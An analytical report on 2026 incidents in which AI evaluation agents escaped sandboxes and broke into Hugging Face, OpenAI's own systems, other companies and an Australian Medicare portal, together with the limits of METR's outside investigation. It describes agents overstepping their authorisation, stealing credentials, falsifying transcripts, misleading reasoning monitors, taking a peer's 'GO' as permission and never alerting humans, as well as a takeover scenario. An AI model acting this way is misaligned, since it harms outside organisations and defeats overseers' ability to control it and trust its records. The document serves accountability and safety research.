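METR sees a lot of altruism in this, and did not notice agents relying on others' work while focusing on their own tasks. But some of the agents that made sacrifices thought they had little to lose, because they believed they were poisoned and would fail anyway. One reasoned, "Our own utility maybe already near zero", before agreeing to end its run early. An agent in that position could still have passed, though, by submitting its calculated flag.

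### 10 July: credentials for Hugging Face

The search that led to Hugging Face had started the previous morning. PHASEONE10841 had noticed that the platform hosted records of another AI model's attempts at CyberGym. The records might contain useful information, but their owner had restricted access. PHASEONE10841 asked on the board whether anyone had Hugging Face credentials, and some agents went looking for them.

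At about 09:40 on 10 July, an agent called 38148c found working credentials exposed on the internet and posted them to the board. METR's account mentions two, while OpenAI counts 14, all of which gave both read and write access. Agents spent the rest of the day trying to create accounts and requesting access to private datasets. A few requests succeeded, others went unanswered, and Hugging Face rejected some agents as bots.

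Up to this point, PHASEONE[big] had not made Hugging Face a priority, and most agents were working on other ways to fool the scorer.

### 11 July: hundreds of agents join the attack

At about 04:40 on 11 July, 38148c uploaded a dataset that made a Hugging Face server return private files, including credentials for the company's own systems. Another agent reproduced the result and posted it to the board. Agents began to drop what they were doing and join in.

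According to METR, 533 agents had already been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, and over 90% of them quickly joined the attack. At least 480 of the roughly 700 participants had therefore been on the board beforehand, helping one another cheat. METR counts an agent as a participant if it attacked Hugging Face or did something clearly meant to help the attack, such as searching for exposed credentials. Some participated only briefly, and many never ran anything on a Hugging Face server.

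At about 16:00 an agent called JAN183411 managed to run its own commands on one of Hugging Face's servers. It became one of the main coordinators of the attack, assigning other agents to separate "lanes". By then more than half the activity on the board was about Hugging Face.

The agents went from that first server to administrator-level access across several groups of machines in less than 13 hours. OpenAI found that they eventually ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one, and downloaded four private code repositories.

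Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 actions that the agents took over five days, according to *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the technology company noze. Of these, 7,677 took place on 11 July, almost twice as many as on any other day. The count starts on 9 July, before the agents had any Hugging Face credentials, because it includes their escape from OpenAI's sandbox.

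### 12 and 13 July: fewer agents, more stolen data

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many of the agents, including JAN183411, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks that something outside the agents shut them down, but could not establish what. By early that morning, all 11 agents that METR had identified as the most important coordinators of the attack were no longer active. PHASEONE[big] had already lost interest. It had hoped that Hugging Face's systems supplied ExploitGym's target programs, which would have let agents replace those programs, but the agents it sent to check found no connection.

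Fewer agents were involved from this point, and METR describes the attack as winding down, but the damage did not lessen. OpenAI's timeline shows that later on 12 July, agents took credentials for Hugging Face's databases and staff messaging system, downloaded a large private CyberGym file, and connected a machine to the company's private network. Early on 13 July they copied the company's source code.

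According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), AI-assisted detection first revealed the intrusion. Hugging Face ended the attack on 13 July by cutting off the agents' access. Some of the remaining agents noticed that their credentials no longer worked. One guessed that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

For all this, the agents had learned little or nothing that would help them trick the scorer.

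### Why the agents joined

METR had AI agents analyse the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could have several motives.

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, its code or access to it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
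| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| A way to reset the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The same analysis found that about 60 agents were mainly interested in the scorer, and about 30 in solutions or records of other attempts. METR did not have time to check these labels in detail, and warned that the two motives were often hard to separate.

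OpenAI puts more weight than METR does on the search for solutions. In July, it said the agents broke into Hugging Face to obtain test solutions, and in August it still called looking up solutions a primary driver. METR's explanation fits the evidence better. By OpenAI's own account, most of the agents already had the correct flag and kept going because they thought it was not enough, so stealing another copy of the answer would not have helped them.

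Many of the agents had no clear plan. One of them, JAN183411, reasoned that other agents' hidden records might contain something new, that it had a large budget, and that it could help the wider group. A vague hope like this is apparently enough to keep an attack going once hundreds of agents are sharing whatever they find.

### What the agents wrote about being out of bounds

The agents often knew they were doing something nobody had asked for. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra". Another acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, but gave its reasons for continuing: "task impossible, peers doing it." METR did not see any agent conclude that hacking Hugging Face was an intended part of its task.

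Ethical concerns sometimes changed what an agent did, but rarely by much. One agent had credentials that would have let it restart or delete Hugging Face's machines. It decided that touching them was too risky, but kept using stolen credentials to look around.

In another case, an agent found that it could send email from the application on Modal and considered asking a dataset's owner for access. It worried that this would amount to social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system) and asked the board for consent. An agent vetoed the idea, and the first agent obeyed. The veto carries the same name as 38148c, which had found the credentials and started the break-in. It apparently considered breaking into a company's servers more acceptable than deceiving a person, though it is hard to see why.

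Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to set aside its doubts. OpenAI describes an agent that paused after recognising that its instructions did not cover harm to real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated this as authorisation and continued, although the other agent had no authority to give it.

METR found one agent that refused to take part. It saw another agent uploading malicious datasets, judged the activity malicious, and decided to stay away. OpenAI quotes others that turned away from the board. When one saw that agents had broken into Hugging Face's servers, it wrote, "Clearly unethical. We won't". Neither account gives a total for refusals, but the 90% participation rate implies at most a few dozen among the agents already on the board.

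None of the agents reported the problem to a human. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found between three and six cases in which an agent considered doing so. Some agents decided that reporting the problem was not their task. Others saw no way to report it and did not look for one, and some posted their concerns on the message board instead. OpenAI had not given the agents an obvious person to contact, but that does little to excuse them, since they were capable of getting into another company's private network.

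### Tampering and concealment

The agents wanted to change their transcripts because they believed the scorer would read them. At least 20% of the agents METR studied clearly expressed an interest in doing so, and under looser definitions the figure was around 50%.

The most successful technique made the transcript show a false action or result. At least 30 agents had used it by the end of 9 July, and on 11 July others found ways to replace an action completely. Agents shared the tools on the board. Early experiments seem to have ended several agents' runs.

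METR found clear evidence of successful tampering in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. This is the share of transcripts with at least one false entry, not the share of the record that is false. All the cases METR found were small, obvious tests, such as a command that should have printed one word but returned another. METR cannot rule out more skilful tampering, which would be harder to find.

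Many agents edited or deleted log files they could reach, usually while recognising that a scorer would probably not use them. As far as METR could tell, the agents did not manage to erase anything already in their transcripts.

OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. This is hard to reconcile with the false results METR saw in the transcripts OpenAI gave it. The two statements may refer to different records or different kinds of tampering. METR's account is more convincing on this point because it gives specific examples.

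Agents frequently reasoned about getting past automated security checks at both companies, but only rarely and weakly about hiding from people. One exception was an agent that proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as a temporary diagnostic test. The agents also tried to alter the record of their actions, but METR found no sign that they tried to disguise their chains of thought, where many of them discussed the cheating openly.

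### OpenAI's own systems, up to 19 July

Agents had also been attacking OpenAI. On 9 July they began trying to plant a modified target program in Artifactory, and on 13 July they regained administrator control of Artifactory. These events overlapped with the attack on Hugging Face. METR did not examine what happened inside OpenAI after 13 July.

The most serious activity came on 19 July. Agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in Artifactory and used it to become administrators again. That model was from the same family as Astra, OpenAI's next major model, but had different later training. Agents then broke out of Artifactory into surrounding systems, gained full control of a group of research machines, and read 956 stored secrets, such as access keys. They also created connections that may have exposed a small part of OpenAI's internal systems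 to the internet.

A monitoring tool had raised an alert at 12:03 that day, before most of this happened. According to OpenAI's timeline, an agent captured a flag at 17:34 by solving its task in the intended way. OpenAI began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37.

OpenAI still did not know that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, which had disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without identifying the attacker. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while responding to the intrusion.

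## The independent investigation and what it could not examine

On 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack, METR published a proposal for how outsiders should investigate such incidents. METR wanted AI companies to log every case of an agent acting against people's intentions and to investigate the worst ones in depth. Independent researchers would ideally lead those investigations, or at least review them closely. OpenAI announced that it would work with METR, and on 29 July the two agreed on terms that were much narrower than the proposal.

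### What METR proposed

According to The Decoder, METR asked which models took part in the behaviour, under what conditions and safeguards, how their reasoning changed, whether they deceived people or worked together, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. It also wanted investigators to find out whether particular training runs had encouraged the behaviour, whether the behaviour had appeared suddenly, and whether the company's planned fixes would deal with the cause.

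To answer these questions, investigators would have to run every model involved and try to reproduce the behaviour in similar situations. Rerunning an agent with one thing changed, such as giving it a task it can solve, helps show why it acted as it did. METR also wanted investigators to interview staff, see complete transcripts and use AI models to search the training data for similar earlier incidents. The most thorough inquiries would include ablation tests, in which researchers remove part of the training data and see how the resulting model's behaviour changes.

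METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months. It suggested that narrower inquiries could come first, so that the public and other interested parties would have the basic facts sooner. The inquiry at OpenAI was one of these narrower inquiries.

### Six days at OpenAI

Wijk and Cotra from METR, and Greenblatt from Redwood Research, who was on contract to METR, arrived at OpenAI on the evening of 29 July, planning to stay two days. OpenAI gave them part of the message board and about 80 transcripts it had selected. They asked for more and received about 200 further transcripts and a full copy of the board, but the copy came late on the last day. In their first draft, they warned that they could not draw confident conclusions.

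On 3 August the investigators sent OpenAI a detailed request for wider data and offered to go ahead without it, as long as they could describe what was missing. OpenAI accepted the offer, saying the full data would take substantially longer to assemble, and invited them back for 5 and 6 August.

During the second visit, the investigators tested how much their transcripts were missing. They took 100 random messages from the board, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written them. They could match only three of the 15 to agents in the transcripts. OpenAI repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the transcripts covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then collected a much fuller set of transcripts, using a simple search for agents that had used the board, and the investigators returned on 15 and 16 August.

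They finished with about 1,300 transcripts. When they repeated the test, they could link 99 of 100 messages to an agent in the set. METR estimates that the transcripts contain a little over 90% of the activity on the main board from 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI deserves credit for this, because the extra data made the company look worse. The investigators didn't discover until their third visit that agents had put false results into their transcripts. If the investigators had stopped after two days, as planned, they would have published a milder account based on an unrepresentative sample.

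METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 in free API credits to analyse the data. OpenAI also raised the investigators' rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. At first, OpenAI's hacking classifiers interfered with the analysis of the transcripts, so the company provided a version of GPT-5.6 Sol without them.

### Seven questions

The inquiry covered seven agreed questions:

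1. Which models took part?
2. What instructions did they have?
3. What did they do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to conceal their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the nature of ExploitGym contribute to the behaviour?

The first six questions resemble ones in METR's July proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was reasonable because impossible tasks did push agents towards cheating. But it was the only question about what had contributed to the behaviour, and it was about the test, while the model's training was off limits.

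| What METR proposed in July | What happened in August |
|---|---|
| Run all the models involved and reproduce the behaviour | Access to GPT-5.6 Sol, but not to the research model behind about 95% of the agents |
| See complete transcripts | About 1,300 transcripts, most with small gaps |
| Interview staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
| Find out whether the incident was part of a pattern | Out of scope |
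| Find out whether the agents would have done worse | Out of scope |
| Trace the behaviour to its origins in training | Out of scope |
| Judge whether the planned fixes would work | Out of scope |
| Take weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on the premises, with publication four weeks after the agreement |

These omissions limit what anyone can conclude from the inquiry. For example, some agents held back from emailing a researcher or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but nobody tested whether they would still have held back with more at stake. No outsider has checked OpenAI's account of how training rewarded break-ins, though it may well be right. The investigators also could not examine whether the research model had influenced OpenAI's public models indirectly, for instance by generating their training data. That matters because OpenAI had stressed that it never intended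 to release the research model.

OpenAI also set the investigation's official period, which ran from 26 June, when a model first gained administrator control of Artifactory, to 13 July, when the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place. But the investigators saw only one transcript from before the board was wiped on 6 July, and almost everything else they saw dated from 7 July or later.

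The period therefore ended six days before agents took control of research machines inside OpenAI. METR could not examine that takeover, which was the part of the incident closest to its main concern, a rogue deployment. In Platformer's *The Hugging Face attack was worse than we thought*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel points out that the public evidence is consistent with agents having set up lasting deployments at OpenAI, or even having copied the model out of OpenAI. Patel doubts that they did. There is also no evidence that they did, but an outside inquiry could have made that absence much more reassuring.

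### Redactions and the missing model

OpenAI agreed that METR could publish the general terms of the inquiry, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information from the report. Nearly everything the investigators had learned was non-public, so the agreement allowed OpenAI to remove almost all of it.

OpenAI seems to have removed material mainly to protect details of its technology. It cut some context about how the research model was trained and used, the size of the agents' budgets and the details of how their sandboxes reset. It also allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' chains of thought. The investigators' private report had contained more than 100, so they paraphrased many of the others. METR states that, apart from the removals it points out, OpenAI took out nothing important to its conclusions. This assurance covers only conclusions about the seven questions.

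OpenAI also commented on several drafts, and the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone in response. But these terms were better than some METR had accepted before. When it reviewed OpenAI's safety tests for the gpt-oss-120b model, METR (2025) worked under a nondisclosure agreement that required OpenAI's approval of the published post.

Neither OpenAI nor the investigators published the exact instructions the agents received. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report omits them, and OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment on the omission. METR only summarises the instructions. They clearly told agents to use the intended vulnerability, but readers can't check whether the wording encouraged an agent to keep going at all costs.

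More seriously, the investigators could not run any experiments on the research model, which was responsible for most of the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident and told METR that OpenAI's own researchers could not use it either. This was a sensible precaution, since the model had just helped break into another company. Everything the investigators wrote about its motives is therefore based on what it did and wrote in July.

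### An OpenAI model as the main reader

The transcripts were about as long as 10,000 typical novels, according to Semafor. Each investigator would have had to read the equivalent of more than 550 novels a day to cover them all. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which produced over 1,000 pages of analysis. They could check only some of that analysis.

The investigators caught mistakes by their analysis agents. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third described an agent's malicious change to Hugging Face's private code without making clear that it was malicious. When the investigators asked another analysis agent to review that case, it suggested that the third might have made the behaviour sound too concerning, because other agents had approved the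 change.

This last example is worrying because the second opinion was worse than the first. METR found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about. Sol had also taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that Sol had lied in its analysis. METR saw no specific case of this but was not confident it would have noticed one. METR's report does not make clear whether the investigators could have used another company's model. Having one re-read even a small sample would have been a valuable check.

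Agents may also have altered the board before OpenAI copied it on 20 July. The day before, they had gained powers that probably allowed them to edit or delete messages. METR thinks it unlikely that they changed much, since they had little reason to. The investigators saw no successful deletions in the transcripts they had, but those transcripts do not cover 19 July.

### The case against calling it independent

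Critics objected most to how much of the investigation OpenAI controlled. One commenter argued that no other industry would call such an inquiry independent, because OpenAI had chosen the scope, could remove material from the report, and could decline to invite METR next time. In the commenter's view, OpenAI could then take credit for openness without facing real scrutiny. The commenter praised the investigators and blamed OpenAI for the terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have access like that of the National Transportation Safety Board, the US agency that investigates air accidents, with a legal duty for companies to cooperate if they would not do so voluntarily.

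A later exchange with Congress supports this argument. Representative Greg Casar had asked OpenAI about several security incidents, and OpenAI referred him to the METR and Redwood investigation, among other documents. In a published reply, Rep. Casar's office (2026) called the answer insufficient and complained that OpenAI had not released the logs. METR had agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident, so METR's work could answer only some of the questions a member of Congress might have.

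In a letter (Sen. Blumenthal's office, 2026), Senator Richard Blumenthal cited a New York Times report that OpenAI had dictated the terms and provided data on only one week, and he asked whether OpenAI had refused the investigators anything they requested. According to METR's own timeline, which partly answers his question, OpenAI did not meet the investigators' request of 3 August but agreed to provide most of what was in a revised request ten days later.

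Senator Hawley's complaint that OpenAI had "redacted many important details", reported in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), referred to OpenAI's own technical report, not the independent investigation. It is still relevant to that investigation because the investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication and had no remit to confirm it. For events outside the dates they examined, the public has to rely largon a company document with gaps. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, outside advisers including the security firm CrowdStrike validated its key findings. This gives the findings some support, but CrowdStrike was advising OpenAI and did not publish its own inquiry alongside METR's.

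OpenAI said it made many of the redactions to protect intellectual property. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI employee who is now chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research nonprofit, rejects this as a reason to restrict access. Khlaaf points out that outsiders can inspect nuclear and aircraft systems, whose makers also have secrets to protect. The comparison is a good one because investigators can see a secret without publishing it, as OpenAI had already shown by handing over more than 1,000 unredacted transcripts. Trade secrets may justify cutting a paragraph about training from a public report, but they are a weak reason to stop investigators from studying the training at all.

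### METR's reply

METR concedes part of the criticism in a footnote. It says that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that it did not want to discourage them from inviting outsiders in after future incidents. These concerns affected its judgement calls during drafting, editing and redaction, but it stands by its substantive conclusions.

This admission is unusually frank, and it is damaging because readers cannot tell which passages METR softened. However, METR's concerns did not stop it from including findings that a company would be unlikely to choose to publish. The report contradicts OpenAI's explanation of why the agents attacked Hugging Face, and it gives examples of false entries in transcripts that OpenAI supplied.

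METR also called the exercise an "excellent precedent", which is too generous. OpenAI set a good example by letting outsiders read raw chains of thought within weeks of an incident and inviting them back when the data proved inadequate. But another company could do the same and still choose a date range that leaves out the worst thing its agents did.

### What surprised Cotra

Cotra published a personal account of the investigation in late August. Before the investigation began, Cotra had assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, or that one agent had created several others. Reports that the agents were leaving each other notes sounded to Cotra like a garbled description of something ordinary. Cotra also believed, like most people, that the agents had attacked Hugging Face to steal answers.

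Cotra was therefore shocked by the number of agents and by the discovery that they had used several message boards. Cotra was also surprised that they already had the answers, that some gave up their own chances to help the group, and that they worked so hard to falsify their transcripts. The investigators learned about the falsified transcripts on their second-to-last day.

Cotra concluded that the incident "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover", in a passage that Platformer quoted. In Cotra's scenario, agents inside an AI company would set up a hidden deployment, bring newer models into it and weaken the systems meant to detect it. As the company handed over more of its work to AI, the agents could come to control how it built future models, which governments and armed forces might by then depend on. Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step, a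 covert and persistent deployment, within about six months.

The 50% mainly conveys how alarmed Cotra was, since nobody has a scale for measuring the distance to an AI takeover. There were good grounds for alarm, because the typical documented case six months earlier was a single agent editing a test or reading an answer file, and in July more than 1,000 agents worked together for days. But the July agents wasted most of their effort on a check that did not exist, and they did little to hide from people. A lasting takeover of a company would take much better judgement and far more stealth. Cotra answers that the agents were not trying to fool human investigators and could have done much better if they had been. The inquiry could not test this because it could not run the model.

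### Which findings hold up

The evidence for what the agents did is strong. The investigators had the messages themselves and could match almost all of a random sample to the agents responsible. Hugging Face's own records also show the intrusion and when it ended. The transcripts did not give a time for each action, so the investigators estimated the times. When they tested their method on about 139,000 known times, the median error was 12 seconds, though a few estimates were off by hours. The broad sequence of events is therefore reliable, but the order of two actions a few minutes apart may not be.

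The figure of 700 attackers is rougher because it depends on how Sol classified each agent and on a broad definition of taking part. The count of transcripts with false entries is best treated as a minimum because Sol's search missed some cases, including one by PHASEONE10841.

METR's explanation of the motive also remains credible, mainly because the agents' own messages about the flags and the scorer support it even without Sol's labels. The finer division between agents mainly interested in the scorer and those mainly after solutions is much less reliable, as is any estimate of how many agents knew they were out of bounds. The quotations show that some knew, but METR checked this in only 10 to 30 transcripts.

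The findings that agents rarely tried to deceive people and apparently erased nothing from their transcripts are the most reassuring, but also the least well supported. Both depend on Sol detecting such behaviour, and its judgments tended to be too charitable. A successful deletion would also leave little evidence. METR plausibly argues that agents capable of this would probably have left some less successful attempts behind. OpenAI's own search for severe deception had found nothing notable when its researchers spoke to the investigators, but it was still unfinished.

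## Further disclosures and the road to a Senate hearing

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. It wrote that an autonomous system of AI agents had carried out the whole attack, but it could not tell which model the agents ran on. It suggested either a commercial model with bypassed safeguards or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both guesses were wrong, because the agents belonged to a leading AI company that had turned off safeguards for a test.

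Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement. When it first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, the providers' safeguards blocked its requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. It then used GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. OpenAI later admitted Hugging Face to its programme for vetted security teams.

When OpenAI admitted its part on 21 July, it wrote that its own security team had discovered the activity, but did not say when. According to iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, people familiar with the investigation said OpenAI noticed nothing until well after Hugging Face had contained the attack and the FBI knew about it. OpenAI's August report supports their account. The company's staff had seen earlier signs of trouble with its agents, but they did not detect the activity that led them to the Hugging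 Face attack until 19 July, six days after the attack ended.

On 28 July, OpenAI disclosed that agents had also used four accounts on four other services during the attack, and a few more accounts in other evaluations. It published this alongside Hugging Face's 23-page report, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's technical report of 26 August showed that its agents had been using other people's Hugging Face accounts since May. On 13 May, one agent used an exposed credential to look for a file, and on 26 May others used exposed credentials to set up a relay for web traffic on the platform. OpenAI says it has no evidence that the 26 May activity was connected to the July attack.

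### Anthropic's three incidents, and then a fourth

OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic began on 23 July, stopped all its hacking evaluations that day, and had found three break-ins by the next day. It notified the affected organisations on 27 July and disclosed the break-ins publicly on 30 July in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Its Claude models could have reached the internet in 141,006 runs, and in six of these they broke into the systems of three real organisations. The earliest of the six dated from April. The two organisations that Anthropic initially reached had not noticed anything.

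All three incidents happened in tests involving Irregular, an outside company that builds and helps run evaluations. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but Claude could reach the internet because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding between the two companies. Either company could have caught the mistake by checking the connections beforehand or reading the logs as the tests ran.

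In one test, Irregular had given a fictional target a name that matched a real company's web address. Claude Opus 4.7 had difficulty reaching the simulated target in four runs, so it attacked the real company. It took credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. In every run, the model eventually acknowledged in its reasoning that the system was real but continued. Anthropic's later account adds that the model deleted records.

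Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to PyPI, the public registry from which programmers install Python packages. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including a security company's scanner. Claude stole credentials from the scanner and used them to get further into the company's systems. Early in the run, the model had reasoned that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then decided that it was in a simulation, partly because the system clocks showed 2026.

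In the third incident, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it identified the company as unrelated to the test.

In July, Anthropic judged these incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It was somewhat reassured that its newest model had stopped without being asked. By early September it had changed its mind. While collecting transcripts for METR, it had also found a fourth incident that its first search had missed, from January and involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other cases of similar severity.

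Anthropic changed its assessment because of experiments in which it reran the models from partway through the incidents with some of the evidence altered. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but barely changed what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also showed other copies of Mythos 5 individual outputs from the incident without the earlier context, and they were much more likely to recognise that the system was real. The company concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in ways that justified carrying on. It also said it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

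The research model continued the attack in most of the reruns, so Anthropic thinks its original decision to stop may have been lucky. Opus 4.7, however, was much less likely to proceed when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 case. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, while two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so about 30% of the time. The newer models always described the environment as simulated before doing harm. Because they were right, the result is hard to apply to real systems.

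One finding weakens METR's May argument that monitors reading an agent's reasoning would catch most serious misbehaviour. When Anthropic tested new monitors of this kind on the incidents, they missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led them to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Apparently, an agent can mislead a monitor without trying to hide anything if the monitor accepts a bad excuse in the agent's reasoning.

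METR has agreed to investigate all four incidents. The agreement initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and lets Anthropic's staff share confidential information. These terms are considerably better than METR's terms at OpenAI in August.

### One vendor and several developers

OpenAI's models also reached the internet during one of Irregular's tests, through a combination of a misconfiguration and a vulnerability that they exploited, according to a letter from House Democrats to OpenAI (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026). *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* (The Next Web) counts breaches at three AI developers linked to one vendor, and argues that Anthropic's cases reveal a problem in the supply of evaluations and should not count as four independent failures by models.

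A faulty connection explains how the models got out, but not why Opus 4.7 continued after it had recognised a real company, or why Mythos 5 ignored strong hints that it was online. Anthropic now requires vendors to meet certain conditions before they run unreleased models without safeguards, which should make escapes rarer but will not change how a model behaves once it has escaped.

On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute revealed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had twice interacted with real outside accounts and services during its tests, although the tasks did not require it. The institute also reported an incident with Mythos 5. Meta also disclosed an incident, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu. In mid-September, Google said that its Gemini model had got into several systems by guessing login details, according to an AFP story in Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health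 website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’* (2026).

Anthropic had supplied most of the public cases among the 44 earlier incidents on METR's list. After July, more companies were looking for incidents, and some of those they found had happened months earlier.

### The Medicare portal

In the Australian case, OpenAI had asked an internal agent to research how much Australia's government spent on medicine. On 19 June, the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved public and non-public files. Services Australia, the government agency that owns the portal, did not detect the breach at the time.

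Documents the government later released to parliament show how slowly the news spread. The dates below come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) and are in Australian time.

- **19 June:** The agent breaks into the portal.
- **By 12 August:** OpenAI's security team documents the breach, after a review covering billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that Services Australia uses for security tips from the public.
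- **11 September:** Staff find the email during a daily check of the inbox, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
- **15 September:** Services Australia confirms that the vulnerability exists.
- **19 September:** The prime minister's office learns of the breach.
- **24 September:** Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announces it.

OpenAI waited about four weeks after documenting the breach, and Australia heard of it 83 days after it happened. The government then took nine days to tell its own leaders. Katy Gallagher, the minister responsible for Services Australia, told reporters that many messages to the inbox are hoaxes. The hoaxes help explain the government's delay, but they are also a reason OpenAI should have contacted someone directly.

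In its email, OpenAI wrote that the agent had read parts of internal program files and settings and created a small test file on the server. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent accessed patient records or deleted anything. Albanese likewise said there was no evidence of access to personal information. The damage seems to have been small, though three other government systems may also have been affected, according to Hollingworth (2026) in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"*.

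Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* that Albanese ordered an urgent review to consider new laws and sought advice on whether to refer the case to the police. On 28 September, OpenAI apologised in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) for the unauthorised access and its handling of the response. It agreed to send its chief strategy officer to a parliamentary committee in October, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026).

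### Faulty tests and agents that knew better

These cases differ in how much of the blame belongs to the test and how much to the agent.

| Case | Fault in the test | What the agent did | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Weak isolation and impossible tasks | Broke out, then attacked a company it knew was outside its task | Knowing breach |
| Medicare portal | No known misconfiguration | Got round restrictions after failing to find data | Probably a knowing breach |
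| Opus 4.7 | Open internet and a real company's name | Recognised a real target and continued | Both |
| Mythos 5 | Open internet | Dismissed strong evidence that it was online | Both |
| Anthropic's research model | Open internet | Misread the evidence, then stopped | Mostly a misconfigured test |
| Early Opus 4.6 | Open internet | Broke into third parties after failing to abort its task | Too early to say |

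The Hugging Face case has the clearest evidence that the agents knew they lacked permission, because they wrote that they had none. In the Medicare case, the public evidence concerns the agent's actions much more than its reasoning. Albanese said it "didn't accept no for an answer", which fairly describes its conduct but does not establish what it understood.

The Australian Medicare breach is still the hardest to dismiss, because nobody had instructed the agent to carry out a cyberattack. Anthropic considers its own models' behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody gives them such an instruction. OpenAI had asked its agent to look up some figures and intended it to use the internet. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models, so the case does not show that those models would do the same.

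### What Congress asked for

Congress first wrote to OpenAI on 31 July. Andy Ogles, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on cybersecurity, and Delia Ramirez, its senior Democrat, asked for a briefing on how the agents had escaped and why OpenAI had not stopped them in real time. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) published the letter, which set no deadline. The same day, Public Citizen's *An Open Letter to Members of the United States Congress* (2026) called for an immediate congressional investigation.

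On 10 August, Greg Casar of Texas, Doris Matsui of California and 27 other House Democrats sent OpenAI a much more demanding letter, with 23 questions and a request for its logs. They asked when OpenAI had learned of the attack, what instructions its agents had received, and whether any agents had left notes for later models. They also asked how often agents had overstepped their authority in the past year, and how many of those cases OpenAI had disclosed to governments or affected third parties. In a separate letter, 22 signatories asked Anthropic what protocols it had introduced since its own breaches, according to The Next Web's *House Democrats want answers from OpenAI and Anthropic*.

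OpenAI replied on 31 August, a week after the deadline, but did not release the logs, according to Rep. Casar's office. By then, OpenAI's security team had already documented the Medicare breach, the kind of case the Democrats had asked about, but Australia did not learn of it for another ten days.

Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, sent a letter on 9 September about the limits on the outside investigation and the scale of the agents' activity. His office cited researchers' discovery of nearly 20,000 posts and suggested that the operation was broader than OpenAI had acknowledged. *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman*, published by his office, describes the letter as a request for records and information.

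That same Wednesday, 9 September, OpenAI asked Congress for mandatory national safety rules, including a requirement to give written notice when a model gets round security controls. On the same day, Washington time, it notified Services Australia by email of a breach from June. The email arrived early on 10 September in Canberra.

Senator Josh Hawley opened his investigation on 10 September, according to the Associated Press, though CyberScoop dates his letter to a Tuesday. He sent OpenAI 16 questions about the attack and its response, with answers due by 1 October. He also asked for a wide range of documents on the incident and the company's internal policies, according to Axios. He called it "reckless" to continue testing after staff had seen agents misbehave.

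The Next Web's *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident* argues that Hawley's involvement made the pressure on OpenAI bipartisan, though Ogles had already done that in July. Hawley went further by opening a formal investigation, and he could call a hearing. The article's better point is that OpenAI had already published a detailed timeline, so the useful questions were why it restarted the evaluations in July, who approved the restart, and who heard about the warning signs in May.

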